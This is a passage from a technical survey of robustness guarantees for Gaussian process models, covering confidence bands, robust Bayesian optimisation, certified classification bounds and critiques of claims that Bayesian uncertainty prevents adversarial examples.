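This is useful when the variance is small everywhere in T, but it can be far too loose. In the earlier example with lengthscale 10 and no measurement near x\*, both variances are 1 and the mean is flat. With β = 2, the band allows the function to change by 4 over a distance of 0.1, although the standard deviation of that change is only 0.01. The covariance makes such a large change practically impossible, but the band does not account for it.

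With an exact measurement at x\*, nothing is lost, because v(x\*) is then zero and √v(x) equals s(x), the standard deviation of the change.

A simple repair is to build the band for the change itself:

|f(x) − f(x\*)| ≤ |m(x) − m(x\*)| + βs(x)

If the GP generated f, the union bound works as before, with s(x) in place of √v(x). For 100 inputs in the long-lengthscale example, β = 3.48 and the bound on the change is 0.035. If f is instead a fixed function with bounded norm, the original β still applies. Srinivas and colleagues derive their band by showing that the error f − m has a norm of at most β in the function space of the posterior covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error at x is then at most β√v(x) in magnitude, and the errors at x and x\* differ by at most βs(x). With β = 2, the bound on the change falls from 4 to 0.02.

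The ordinary band is still the right tool for a fixed requirement, such as f(x) staying above a safety limit everywhere in T. One only has to check that m(x) − β√v(x) is above the limit throughout T. Ignoring the covariance does much less harm here because the requirement concerns the function's height.

### When the kernel or the norm bound is wrong

The predictive variance and the failure probability both come from the same kernel, so a bad kernel can make both wrong. For example, suppose the true function is sin(2πx) and someone measures it exactly at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, where it is zero. A squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 3 and prior variance 1 predicts zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 at x = 0.25, where the true value is 1. The model also gives a practically zero probability that the function changes by 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 0.25, since that would be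 a change of about 700 standard deviations. The true function changes by 1 between those points, so it is not robust there.

Fitting the kernel to the data makes this example worse. With three readings of zero, the fitted prior variance is zero, so the fitted model has no uncertainty anywhere. A norm bound B doesn't help either unless it comes from outside knowledge, because data can rule out a B that is too small but can never confirm that B is large enough. The three readings are consistent with a norm of zero, but any function that passes through them and reaches 1 at x = 0.25 has a norm of at least 1,400 under this kernel.

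Far from the data, a wrong lengthscale spoils only the robustness calculation, because the error bar there is the same for every lengthscale.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of wrong lengthscales. When the true lengthscale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the band always contained the function. When the true lengthscale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the band failed more often than it should for 2 of 50 functions at ε = 0.1 and for 13 of 50 at ε = 0.0001. The average β was smaller in the second case (3.88 instead of 4.20 at ε = 0.1), although the model needed a wider band. The failures appeared with only one of their two ways of generating test functions, so a simulation may show no failures just because its test functions are easy.

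They are roughly right that choosing too short a lengthscale is safe, but wrong that it requires no change to B. B has to increase because a function's norm can be larger under a shorter lengthscale. For example, a function that equals 1 at two inputs 0.2 apart can have a norm as low as 1.02 under lengthscale 0.5, but its norm is at least 1.12 under lengthscale 0.2. The norm can grow by a factor of up to (true lengthscale / model lengthscale)^(d/2) in d dimensions. With a true lengthscale of 0.5 and a model lengthscale of 0.2, this factor is 1.6 in one dimension and 98 in ten.

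Some bands are also designed to hold when the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues derive one that assumes the model's kernel differs from the true one by at most a known amount at every pair of inputs. It has some width even where v(x) is zero, and it depends on the labels. In their experiment it contained every function, but its average width was about 95, while the example function they plot has norm 2 and so, with a prior variance of 1, must stay between −2 and 2. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) instead assume that the kernel parameters lie in a given range. This seems more practical to me, because an engineer can often say that a quantity varies over metres rather than millimetres, but hardly anyone can bound the error in a kernel.

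### Bayesian optimisation with SafeOpt and StableOpt

Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to choose which settings of a machine or experiment to try next. A bad setting can sometimes do damage, so SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) tries only settings where the lower edge of the band is above a safety limit.

In the single-observation example, with a reading of 1.5 at x = 0 and a limit of 0, a band with β = 3.48 certifies inputs up to 0.41 away, whereas the pointwise value of 1.96 would have allowed 0.68. This certificate covers the chosen input but not small deviations from it, so it no longer applies if the algorithm chooses 0.40 and the machine runs at 0.50. A user who expects input errors of up to 0.1 would have to require the band's lower edge to be above the limit at every input within 0.1 of the chosen one, which leaves only inputs up to 0.31 away.

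StableOpt builds the neighbourhood into the search. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, look for the input whose worst value nearby is as high as possible. Write T(x) for the neighbourhood of x, and u and l for the upper and lower edges of the current band. In each round, StableOpt

- chooses the centre x̃ that maximises the smallest value of u over T(x̃),
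- finds the input z in T(x̃) where l is smallest,
- measures the function at z and updates the band.

The algorithm chooses the centre optimistically and the perturbation pessimistically. After the last round, it reports the centre with the highest guaranteed worst value, which is the smallest value of l over the centre's neighbourhood.

If the band holds, the best achievable worst-case value is at most u(z), and the worst value around x̃ is at least l(z). The chosen centre therefore falls short of the best one by at most u(z) − l(z) = 2β√v(z). The variance at z alone bounds this shortfall, even though the worst case is taken over a whole neighbourhood, because the algorithm picks z where the lower edge is lowest. Measuring at z reduces that variance, and the information gain limits how often it can still be large.

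This leads to their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − ε, the reported input's worst-case value is within δ of the best possible after N rounds, provided that

N / (β²γ) ≥ C/δ², where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Halving δ requires at least four times as many measurements. For the squared-exponential kernel in p dimensions, N must grow roughly as (1/δ²)(ln(1/δ))²ᵖ. No algorithm can do better than about (1/δ²)(ln(1/δ))^(p/2), because a function may contain narrow, hard-to-find valleys that an adversary could push the input into. Their formula for β is nearly the same as Chowdhury and Gopalan's but uses the actual noise variance in the model, so it needs the R/√λ correction when that variance is below 1.

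A test function of two variables has a highest peak of 20.82, but moving up to 0.5 away from it can lower the value to −22.34. For the most stable input, the lowest value within the same distance is −4.33. Over 100 repetitions of 100 rounds each, StableOpt did much better than GP-UCB and two GP-UCB variants that take the neighbourhood into account. In later rounds, the other methods tended to report inputs near the high, fragile peak. StableOpt also did best at finding robot movements that push an object close to two possible targets, except in some of the earliest rounds.

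These experiments show that the selection rule works, but they don't test the guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues found the theoretical β too conservative and used 2 throughout. For the two-input test function, they also fitted the kernel to 500 function values before the search began, five times as many as the search used. Someone optimising an expensive experiment wouldn't have those values and would start with a much less reliable kernel.

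## Robustness of the decision drawn from the model

Whether the predictive variance affects a model's decision, and therefore the robustness of that decision, depends on the number of classes and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Regression with equal and unequal costs

Patanè and colleagues use the posterior mean as the decision for symmetric losses in general, including squared-error loss, so v(x) does not affect the decision.

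The predictive variance affects the best decision whenever the loss is asymmetric. If each unit of underprediction adds nine times as much loss as each unit of overprediction, the decision with the lowest expected loss is m(x) + 1.28√(v(x) + σ²), the value that a new measurement has a 90% chance of staying below.

In the earlier example with lengthscale 0.1 and an exact measurement of 0 at x\* = 0, the posterior mean is zero everywhere, so the decision under squared-error loss is perfectly robust. The lopsided decision, however, rises from 0 at x\* to 1.02 at x = 0.1, because the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.80.

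### Two classes

With two classes and both kinds of error weighted equally, the probit model's decision depends only on the sign of m(x), so the variance never changes the predicted class. The same holds if the logistic function replaces the probit, because it is also symmetric about one half.

Patanè and colleagues write of classification in general that "the decisions are affected by variance". This is true when the user sets a threshold other than one half, but not when there are two classes and both kinds of error are weighted equally.

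The earlier system acts only if the class probability is at least 0.9, which requires a latent mean of at least 1.28√(1 + v). With a latent mean of 2, the system stops acting once v exceeds 1.44.

With a low threshold, more variance can trigger the action instead of preventing it. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose probability of disease is above 0.1. A latent mean of −2 gives a probability of 0.023 at v = 0 and 0.159 at v = 3, so the clinic refers the patient only at the higher variance.

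### Several classes

With three or more classes, variance can change the predicted class even if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a model of handwritten digits gives a score of exactly 0 to both "3" and "5", while the score for "8" has mean −0.5. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of the class's score.

| Variance of the score for "8" | P("3") | P("5") | P("8") |
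|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

In the second row, "8" is the most probable class although its mean score is the lowest. With a standard deviation of 5, its score is usually far above or far below the other two. When it is far above, "8" gets nearly all the probability, and when it is far below, the probability is split between "3" and "5". The "8" becomes the most probable class once the variance of its score exceeds about 4.7.

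If an input moves away from the data and only this variance rises, the predicted class can change even though all three latent means stay the same. Bounding the means over T is therefore not enough to certify a decision among several classes.

### The range of class probabilities over T

Patanè and colleagues compute the lowest and highest probability that each class receives anywhere in T. They first find limits on m(x) and v(x) over T, using linear bounds on the kernel values, as in the method for bounding φ₁.

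The upper limit of v(x) is much easier to find than the lower one, because finding the largest v is a convex problem, like finding ξ earlier. Finding the smallest v means maximising a convex function that can have many local maxima, and this is NP-hard in general. The method therefore computes a safe lower limit instead, which requires 2n + 1 linear programs for n training points.

For two classes, they then combine the worst mean with the worst variance. The class probability always rises with the mean, so the lowest probability uses the lowest mean. The choice of variance depends on the sign of that mean, because variance pulls the probability towards one half. The largest variance gives the lowest probability if the mean is positive, and the smallest variance does if it is negative. The highest probability uses the highest mean, with the smallest variance if that mean is positive and the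 largest if it is negative.

With v between 0.2 and 3 over T, the probit model gives these limits:

| Range of m over T | Lower limit on the probability | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.60 (m = 0.5, v = 3) | 0.97 (m = 2, v = 0.2) |
| −0.5 to 2 | 0.32 (m = −0.5, v = 0.2) | 0.97 (m = 2, v = 0.2) |
| −2 to −0.5 | 0.03 (m = −2, v = 0.2) | 0.40 (m = −0.5, v = 3) |

The limits may be too cautious because the lowest mean and the largest variance can occur at different inputs. Splitting T into smaller boxes reduces this problem.

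The lower limit on the class probability is above one half exactly when the lowest mean is positive. Checking whether a two-class decision can change therefore doesn't require the variance bounds, which take the most computation. With 1,000 training points and 10 inputs, the optimization problem for the largest variance has about 12,000 variables, and its solution time grows with the cube of that number. Bounding the mean requires only a sum over the training points.

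For several classes, they divide the space of possible scores into boxes. Within a box, the softmax probability of a class is lowest at the corner where its own score is lowest and all the others are highest. They multiply this value by the smallest probability that the scores fall in the box for any x in T, and add up the results. (The printed formula for the mean of one score given the others has a minus sign where it needs a plus.)

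They certify the decision by checking that the lowest probability of the chosen class over T is above the highest probability of every other class. A model can fail this check and still be robust. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 at one end of T and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at the other. The first class has the highest probability at both ends, but its lowest probability, 0.40, is below the second class's highest, 0.45. *Adversarial robustness guarantees for classification with Gaussian Processes*, the earlier conference version, gives the exact condition, that the chosen class must have the highest probability at each input in T.

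### What the convergence theorem promises

For any ε > 0, the branch-and-bound search ends after finitely many splits with lower and upper bounds on the lowest class probability that are at most ε apart. The same holds for the highest class probability. Stopping the search early still gives valid bounds, but they are further apart.

As with the bound on φ₁, the search can take far too long when many inputs may change. The number of boxes in the space of scores also grows like 1/ε^C with C classes, which is a million for three classes and ε = 0.01.

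Computing the lowest probability to within ε does not always settle the decision. If that probability is 0.505 in a two-class problem and ε is 0.01, the search may end with limits of 0.498 and 0.507. Because 0.5 lies between them, the user has to choose a smaller ε and continue.

### A gradient attack that missed adversarial examples

Patanè and colleagues tested their method on four two-class problems, each with a squared-exponential kernel. They trained on 1,000 examples for the synthetic data and the two image datasets.

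| Data | Task | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | two shifted Gaussian clouds in the plane | about 98% |
| SPAM | junk mail or not, from 11 features | about 93% |
| MNIST38 | handwritten 3 or 8, 14 × 14 pixels | about 98% |
| F-MNIST-TS | T-shirt or shirt, 14 × 14 pixels | about 90% |

T contained every input that differs from the original by at most γ in each coordinate. For the images, only pixels selected by SIFT could change, as in the earlier MNIST experiment.

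They chose one test point from each data set, increased γ step by step, and compared their limits with the results of a gradient attack, which uses the slope of the model's prediction to choose the direction in which to push the input. The branch-and-bound search found adversarial examples for all four points. The attack found none for the points from Synthetic2D and MNIST38, and for F-MNIST-TS it underestimated how far the class probability could fall. It did well only on SPAM, where the model was nearly linear around the chosen point.

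The attack failed because it treats the model as linear. It targets the posterior mean and ignores the variance, but that did not cause the failure, since the mean alone decides between two classes. At the Synthetic2D point, the gradient points away from the decision boundary, so a larger γ only lets the attack go further in the wrong direction. The four hand-picked points show that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness, though they can't show how often this happens.

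### The effect of the approximate posterior

Patanè and colleagues also compared classifiers trained with Laplace's method and with expectation propagation (EP). For 50 random test points from each data set, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest class probability over T with γ = 0.1. A smaller gap indicates a more robust classifier.

EP was consistently more robust. Its advantage was about fivefold on Synthetic2D and MNIST38, and smallest on SPAM. The gap shrank as the number of steps used to fit the kernel parameters increased from 10 to 40 to 100. They conclude that robustness increases with the accuracy of the posterior, and contrast this with deep neural networks, where other researchers have found that more accurate models tend to be less robust.

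The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Further fitting steps change the kernel, so they produce a different model as well as a better-trained one. A comparison with a long simulation of the exact posterior, like the one Kuss and Rasmussen ran, would be a more direct test.

The size of the gap also depends on where the probabilities lie. If m/√(1 + v) falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the class probability drops by 0.013. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the probability drops by 0.067, five times as much. In Kuss and Rasmussen's examples, EP gave more extreme probabilities than Laplace's method, so some of EP's advantage may come from the flat end of the probit curve. The gap also does not measure how far an input must move before its class changes, which is what matters for the decision.

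Large data sets introduce a further approximation, the sparse GP, which summarises the training data with a smaller set of inducing points and so trains much faster. Patanè and colleagues compared three sparse methods on MNIST38 and F-MNIST-TS with γ = 0.15, using 250 to 7,500 training points and 100 to 500 inducing points.

- With FIC (fully independent conditional), more training points generally made the model more robust.
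- VAR, a variational method, showed the same trend up to 2,500 training points. Beyond that, the calculation became numerically unstable, and the correction for this reduced robustness.
- With DTC (deterministic training conditional), more training points made the model slightly less robust on MNIST38 and had little effect on F-MNIST-TS.

The number of inducing points had little effect on robustness. More data generally improved accuracy, so the DTC result on MNIST38 is an exception to the idea that accuracy and robustness increase together.

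The choice of approximation changes m(x), v(x) and c(x, x'), so it changes both the predictive variance at x\* and the robustness around it. A robustness certificate therefore applies to the approximate model. The ε in the convergence theorem bounds the error in the search for the extremes, not the error of the approximation. Patanè and colleagues ran their search with ε = 0.01, far smaller than the difference between EP and Laplace's method on one of Kuss and Rasmussen's images.

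### How many inputs an attacker must change

An attacker may be able to change only a few inputs but change them a lot, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Patanè and colleagues also studied this kind of attack. They ranked each pixel by how far the range of class probabilities shifts when only that pixel changes, then altered the top-ranked pixels until the class changed. They compared this ranking with one from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input. LIME's ranking made the model look more robust than it was on all six images they tried, and for some images, finding an adversarial example with it took more than three times as many changed pixels.

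An attack like this shows that a certain number of changes is enough, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the number needed. The bound holds for every starting input within a fixed domain, including future ones, and not just for one test point.

They count only attacks that turn a confident classification into a confident classification of the other class. Their motivating example is a self-driving car, which should stop if it assigns only a 55% probability to a light being green. The dangerous attack takes it from 99% confidence in red to 99% confidence in green. In their tests, a classification is confident if the latent mean lies below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of its values at the training points. With a fixed probability threshold, a heavily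 regularised model would look perfectly safe if it never reached 95% for any input, as may happen.

The bound applies to the change in the latent mean, m(x) = Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The squared-exponential kernel is a product with one factor for each input, so when one input changes, each term of the sum can rise by at most a fixed number times a kernel bump in the remaining inputs. The peak of the sum of these bumps limits how much changing that one input can raise the mean from any starting point.

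The peak can be bounded by searching a grid and allowing for the space between grid points. With grid spacing h in d dimensions, the true peak is at most exp(h²d/(8ℓ²)) times the highest grid value, which is about 10% more for h = ℓ/2 and d = 3. With many inputs the grid would be too large, so the training points are first projected onto a few dimensions. Projection never moves points further apart, so it can't lower the peak, and the limit remains valid.

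The last step is to add up the largest limits until their sum reaches the gap between the two confident levels. If the gap is 3.0 and the largest limits are 1.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, three changes can raise the mean by at most 2.8, so the attacker must change at least four inputs.

Smith and colleagues ignore the predictive variance and argue that this is safe because variance only moves probabilities towards one half. This argument holds for an attack from one confident class to the other. With a logistic function, going from 5% to 95% requires the latent mean to rise by at least 5.89, and variance can only increase the required rise. (An example in the paper gives 2.94, which only takes the probability from 50% to 95%.) But they state the argument for changes in probability generally, and it doesn't hold in general because a change in variance can change the probability while the mean stays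 fixed, as in the example with the 0.9 threshold.

The bound does not cover attacks that give the wrong class only a bare majority, which may need fewer changes. It also applies only to two-class problems and Laplace's method, and the paper describes it as "arguably still quite loose". Replacing the training data with at most about 30 inducing points helped to tighten it.

### The probability that one random answer is wrong

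Variance has a direct effect if the classifier itself is random. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples*, fit a noise-free GP regression to the labels +1 and −1. To classify x, they draw one value from the Gaussian distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x) and output its sign. If the attacker starts from a training point labelled +1, the attack succeeds when the draw is negative, which has probability

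Φ( −m(x) / √v(x) )

The theorem bounds this probability at a single perturbed input x. The probability that a sample function becomes negative somewhere in T would be larger.

The bound uses only two training points, the original x₁ and the nearest point with the opposite label, x₂. Write k₁ and k₂ for the kernel values between x and these points, and κ for the kernel value between x₁ and x₂. With prior variance 1, the two points alone give

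m₂ = (k₁ − k₂) / (1 − κ)

v₂ = 1 − (k₁² + k₂² − 2κk₁k₂) / (1 − κ²)

More data can only lower the variance, so v(x) is at most v₂. If the mean is positive, a larger variance makes a negative draw more likely, so v₂ is the worst case. Maeshima and Otsuka assume that the mean from the full data is positive and within ε of m₂, where ε measures the influence of the other training points. The success probability is then at most Φ(−(m₂ − ε)/√v₂), which they replace with the simpler, slightly larger bound ½ exp(−(m₂ − ε)²/(2v₂)).

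For example, suppose the lengthscale is 1, ε = 0, and a training point at 0 is labelled +1. If the attacker moves the input to 0.5, the result depends on where the nearest training point labelled −1 lies.

| Position of the nearest −1 | m₂ | v₂ | Probability of a negative draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.178 | 6.3% |
| 1.2 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 21% |

When the opposite label is closer, the variance is about two-thirds lower, but the attack is more than three times as likely to succeed. The extra measurement constrains the function more tightly near x, but to values closer to zero.

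An ordinary classifier, which outputs the more probable class, would answer +1 in both cases. The theorem assumes a positive mean at every input at the given distance from x₁, and therefore that an ordinary classifier has no adversarial example there. The bound covers only mistakes from the random draw. Maeshima and Otsuka call their result a generalisation of the one by Smith and colleagues because it allows other kernels. But a limit on this probability does not limit the number of inputs an attacker must change.

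They report that an experiment with ImageNet photographs agreed with the theory, and that changing the kernel's parameters changes the bound. But the proof has a gap. The theorem treats the perturbation that brings x closest to x₂ as the worst of its size. Their proof of this assumes that x is further from x₁ than x₂ is, a condition that the theorem does not state and that excludes small perturbations.

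Without this condition the bound can fail. Suppose there are two input dimensions, the lengthscale is 1, and the only data are two points with opposite labels, 0.2 apart. If the attacker moves the input by 0.098 straight towards the other point, the mean is 0.020, the variance is 0.00005, and the theorem limits the success probability to 0.9%. Turning the perturbation by about 11 degrees raises the mean to 0.040, which alone would make the attack harder, but it also raises the variance to 0.00043, and the attack succeeds with probability 2.8%. The two data points give no information about the slope perpendicular to the line between them, so even a small step in that direction adds a lot of uncertainty.

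## The argument that good uncertainty rules out adversarial inputs

There is a good argument for treating low variance as a sign of safety. If a perturbed input is still close to training data of the right class, a smooth model should classify it correctly. If it is not, the training data contains nothing similar and the model should be uncertain. No input should therefore be classified both confidently and wrongly. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) turn this reasoning into a theorem for Bayesian neural networks and extend it to any model that meets the same conditions. GPs are natural candidates, because Bayesian neural networks converge to them as width grows.

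### The theorem and its premises

Gal and Smith call a two-class prediction confident if the probability of one class is above 1 − ε, and suggest ε = 0.1. They count two kinds of input as adversarial examples:

- an input far from the training data that the model classifies confidently,
- a slightly perturbed version of a confidently classified input that the model confidently puts in the other class.

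A change from 60% to 40% does not count, so this is a weaker requirement than decision robustness.

The theorem has three premises. First, no training input has both labels, and the model gives every training input its correct label with probability 1. Second, the model has the same invariances as the data. For example, if rotating an input never changes its class, then rotating it never changes the model's output, so one training input represents all its rotated versions. Third, the model's uncertainty is above a fixed level everywhere outside balls around the training inputs and their transformed versions.

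The third premise measures uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. If half the networks give class +1 a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0, the mutual information is one bit. If they all give it 0.5, the mutual information is zero, because the predictions are uncertain but identical. The required level is H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, which is 0.47 bits for ε = 0.1.

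Because the output is continuous and correct at each training input, it stays confident and correct within some ball around that input. Outside these balls, the mutual information is above H(ε). The entropy is at least as large as the mutual information, so neither class has a probability above 1 − ε. Every input with a confident prediction therefore lies in one of the balls, where the prediction is correct.

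Taken literally, the third premise excludes every continuous model trained on both classes. At the edge of a ball, continuity keeps the predicted class's probability at 1 − ε or more, so the entropy there is at most H(ε). But the edge lies outside the ball, where the premise requires entropy above H(ε). The contradiction disappears if the premise requires only that both class probabilities be at most 1 − ε outside the balls, and the proof still works. But the premise then assumes most of the conclusion, because it directly rules out confident predictions away from the training inputs.

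Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove that an idealised model exists. The theorem also gives no perturbation size. Continuity guarantees that each ball has a positive radius, but the radius could be tiny. If two training inputs with opposite labels are close together, a small step can lead from one ball to the other.

### Fit and coverage in a GP

A probit GP classifier never meets the first premise exactly, because Φ(f) is strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite score. It can still be confident. With one label of +1 and prior variance a², the exact probability that a second label at the same input is also +1 is

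½ + arcsin( a² / (1 + a²) ) / π

For a² = 25 this is 0.911, the value in Kuss and Rasmussen's example. It reaches 0.9 only if a² is at least 19.4.

Replacing a² in the numerator of the same formula with the kernel value k(x, x₁) gives the radius of the ball. For a² = 25 and a squared-exponential kernel, the prediction is confident up to 0.148 lengthscales from the labelled point and nowhere else. So the weakened third premise holds for a single isolated label. But a model that is confident only this close to its training inputs will reject most valid inputs unless the data are very dense.

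Gal and Smith point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects everything beyond a fixed distance has no adversarial examples, but has poor coverage. They use the invariances to guard against this. In their example, the data lie on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and each sphere is one class. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere.

A GP can have this invariance. If the kernel is squared-exponential in the distance from the centre, ‖x‖, with lengthscale 0.05, one exact reading on each sphere reduces the variance to zero everywhere on both. Halfway between the spheres, the variance is almost back to its prior value, so the argument works as intended in this case.

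The argument fails on the same spheres with the ordinary squared-exponential kernel. Suppose there are 1,000 noise-free training points in 500 dimensions, half on each sphere. A new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.3 from the nearest training point on that sphere, but only 0.3 from the outer sphere, where the other class lies. With a lengthscale of 1.3 and prior variance 1, the predictive standard deviation at a typical new point is more than 0.4. If an attacker pushes an inner training point straight out to the other sphere, the standard deviation at the pushed point is at most 0.23. Any variance threshold that flags the pushed point therefore also flags most valid new points.

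### How much depends on the prior

In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) trained a classifier on 1,000 points from 500-dimensional spheres. The classifier was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. This is also a GP classifier, because a weighted sum with Gaussian weights is a GP. They then searched each sphere for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability.

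| Method | Average probability of the true class on validation points | Highest probability of the wrong class found |
|---|---|---|
| Single best fit (MAP) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Laplace's method | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Variational approximation | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Posterior sampling (MCMC) | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| MCMC with a prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 |

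The single best fit made practically no errors on 100,000 validation points, yet the search found a point that it misclassified with near certainty. Sampling from the posterior removed the false confidence, but it still misclassified its worst point, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.558. Laplace's method did well on the adversarial points only because it was equally uncertain about everything.

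The last row uses the same data and kind of sampling but a different prior. Bekasov and Murray gave all the weights a common unknown mean, because the correct boundary is a sphere, which corresponds to nearly equal weights. Ignoring their rescaling of the features, this adds to the kernel a term proportional to ‖x‖²‖x'‖², which no rotation changes. Apart from Laplace's method, which gave near-even probabilities everywhere, only this approach correctly classified even the worst point found.

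The choice of this prior relied on knowing that the classes were spheres. For photographs, nobody can specify every change that leaves the class the same. A poor prior also affects the reported uncertainty, so a user can't rely on the variance to reveal that the prior is poor.

### How fast the variance and the mean can change

Gal and Smith's third premise requires uncertainty to rise soon after an input moves away from the data. They concede that a GP's uncertainty may rise "too slowly or not at all", depending on the kernel, and conjecture a link between a model's uncertainty and how fast its output can change. Earlier sections give both how fast a GP's uncertainty rises and how fast its output can change.

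With a squared-exponential kernel and lengthscale 3, function values at two inputs 0.3 apart have a prior correlation of 0.995, so the prior standard deviation of their difference is about 0.1a. Conditioning on data can't increase this standard deviation, and √v can't change by more than this amount between the two inputs. A perturbation of length 0.3 can therefore raise √v by at most about a tenth of a prior standard deviation.

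The posterior mean can change by up to the same 0.1a times its kernel norm ‖m‖. With a fixed kernel, doubling every label doubles ‖m‖ but leaves the limit on √v unchanged. So the variance is not guaranteed to rise before the mean crosses the decision boundary.

For example, take a = 1 and exact readings of −5 and 5 at x = 0 and x = 1. Between x = 0.35 and x = 0.65, the mean rises from −1.52 to 1.52, while the standard deviation is 0.018 at both ends. If these values were scores in a probit classifier, the probability of class +1 would rise from 0.06 to 0.94. Both predictions are confident, and the variance doesn't indicate that the predicted class changes between them. The change is correct if the true boundary lies at 0.5, but a serious error if it lies at 0.9.

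A change from 10% to 90% requires the latent mean to rise by at least 2.56. For a = 1, the table compares this rise with the largest standard deviation that a perturbation can produce when it starts from an input with zero variance.

| Perturbation, in lengthscales | Largest possible √v(x) | Smallest ‖m‖ that allows a confident change of class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 8.6 |
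| 1 | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.9 |

For small perturbations, a small norm gives protection and the variance gives practically none. A norm of 26 is not extreme, since 1,000 exact labels of ±1 at nearly independent inputs already give 31.6. (The limit then no longer excludes a confident change of class, but it doesn't show that one exists.)

The variance limits matter less for larger perturbations. In an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the input by 2.8, nearly one lengthscale if ℓ = 3. The standard deviation could then rise to 0.76, depending on the direction of the change, but an attacker can look for a direction in which it rises less. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) found such attacks on GP classifiers in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*.

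The premise can still fail when the kernel is correct. In the earlier example with 100 training images, a typical sample function changed by many standard deviations at the worst nearby image. If the true function behaves like a typical sample, someone who can recognise the true class may find an image where the model's error is many times its error bar.

Gal and Smith tested their argument on synthetic digits with known density. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. At a perturbation size of 0.2, an attack changed the label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed 23% for the Bayesian network. However, they calculated each gradient from a single network drawn from the posterior, which is a weak way to attack a prediction averaged over many networks. A stronger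 attack might have succeeded much more often.

### Gradients that cancel on average

A related argument applies even if the variance doesn't rise. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail if averaging over the posterior makes that gradient vanish. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove that this happens for very wide Bayesian networks with unlimited data, full training and an uninformative prior.

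The argument depends on the assumption that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. With unlimited data, every network in the posterior fits perfectly on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it. The networks disagree off the surface. For every network whose loss rises in a direction perpendicular to the surface, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. An uninformative prior gives them equal weight, so the slopes cancel.

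*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for GPs that holds for any number of training points. If all the data lie in a linear subspace and the kernel depends only on distance or on a dot product, the posterior mean has zero slope perpendicular to the subspace at every point in it.

For the squared-exponential kernel, an even stronger result holds. Moving an input x in the subspace by a perpendicular displacement q adds ‖q‖² to its squared distance from every training input, so every kernel value shrinks by the same factor:

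m(x + q) = exp( −‖q‖² / (2ℓ²) ) m(x)

The mean moves towards zero but never changes sign, so a perpendicular perturbation of any size cannot change a two-class decision. If four border pixels are black in all training images and an attacker raises each by 0.5, the mean falls by 5.4% when ℓ = 3. Adding q to a change inside the subspace doesn't help the attacker either, because it scales the mean by the same factor.

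The protection does not cover changes inside the subspace, where the mean may be steep. It also applies only to the average slope. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the variance of the slope perpendicular to the subspace generally stays above zero, so individual sample functions can still be steep in those directions.

For curved data, they expect the result to hold approximately if the surface is nearly flat over the distance at which training points influence a prediction. A GP with readings of 1 all around a circle supports this. The mean falls outward by 0.55 per lengthscale when the circle's radius is one lengthscale, but by only 0.05 per lengthscale when the radius is ten lengthscales.

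The experiments that first supported the claim have not held up. Carbone and colleagues attacked networks trained on handwritten digits and reported the percentage of images still classified correctly. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) corrected the public code and repeated the attacks. FGSM attacks take one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, while PGD attacks take many smaller steps.

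| Posterior approximation and attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original results gave reason to doubt the attacks. Random changes of the same size did more damage, leaving the HMC network with only 85.0% of images correctly classified. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence of vanishing gradients. Feng and colleagues traced it to numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero, and to code that applied the softmax function twice. The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when an attacker should average the predictions first and then take the gradient of the loss.

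In new experiments with four approximation methods, Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between Bayesian and ordinary networks. PGD reduced an HMC network's accuracy on the digits from 99.3% to 0.6%, and an ordinary network's to 1.1%. They dispute that the theorem explains how real networks behave, but not the theorem itself. Carbone and colleagues had themselves noted that nobody can measure how close a trained network is to the theorem's limit.

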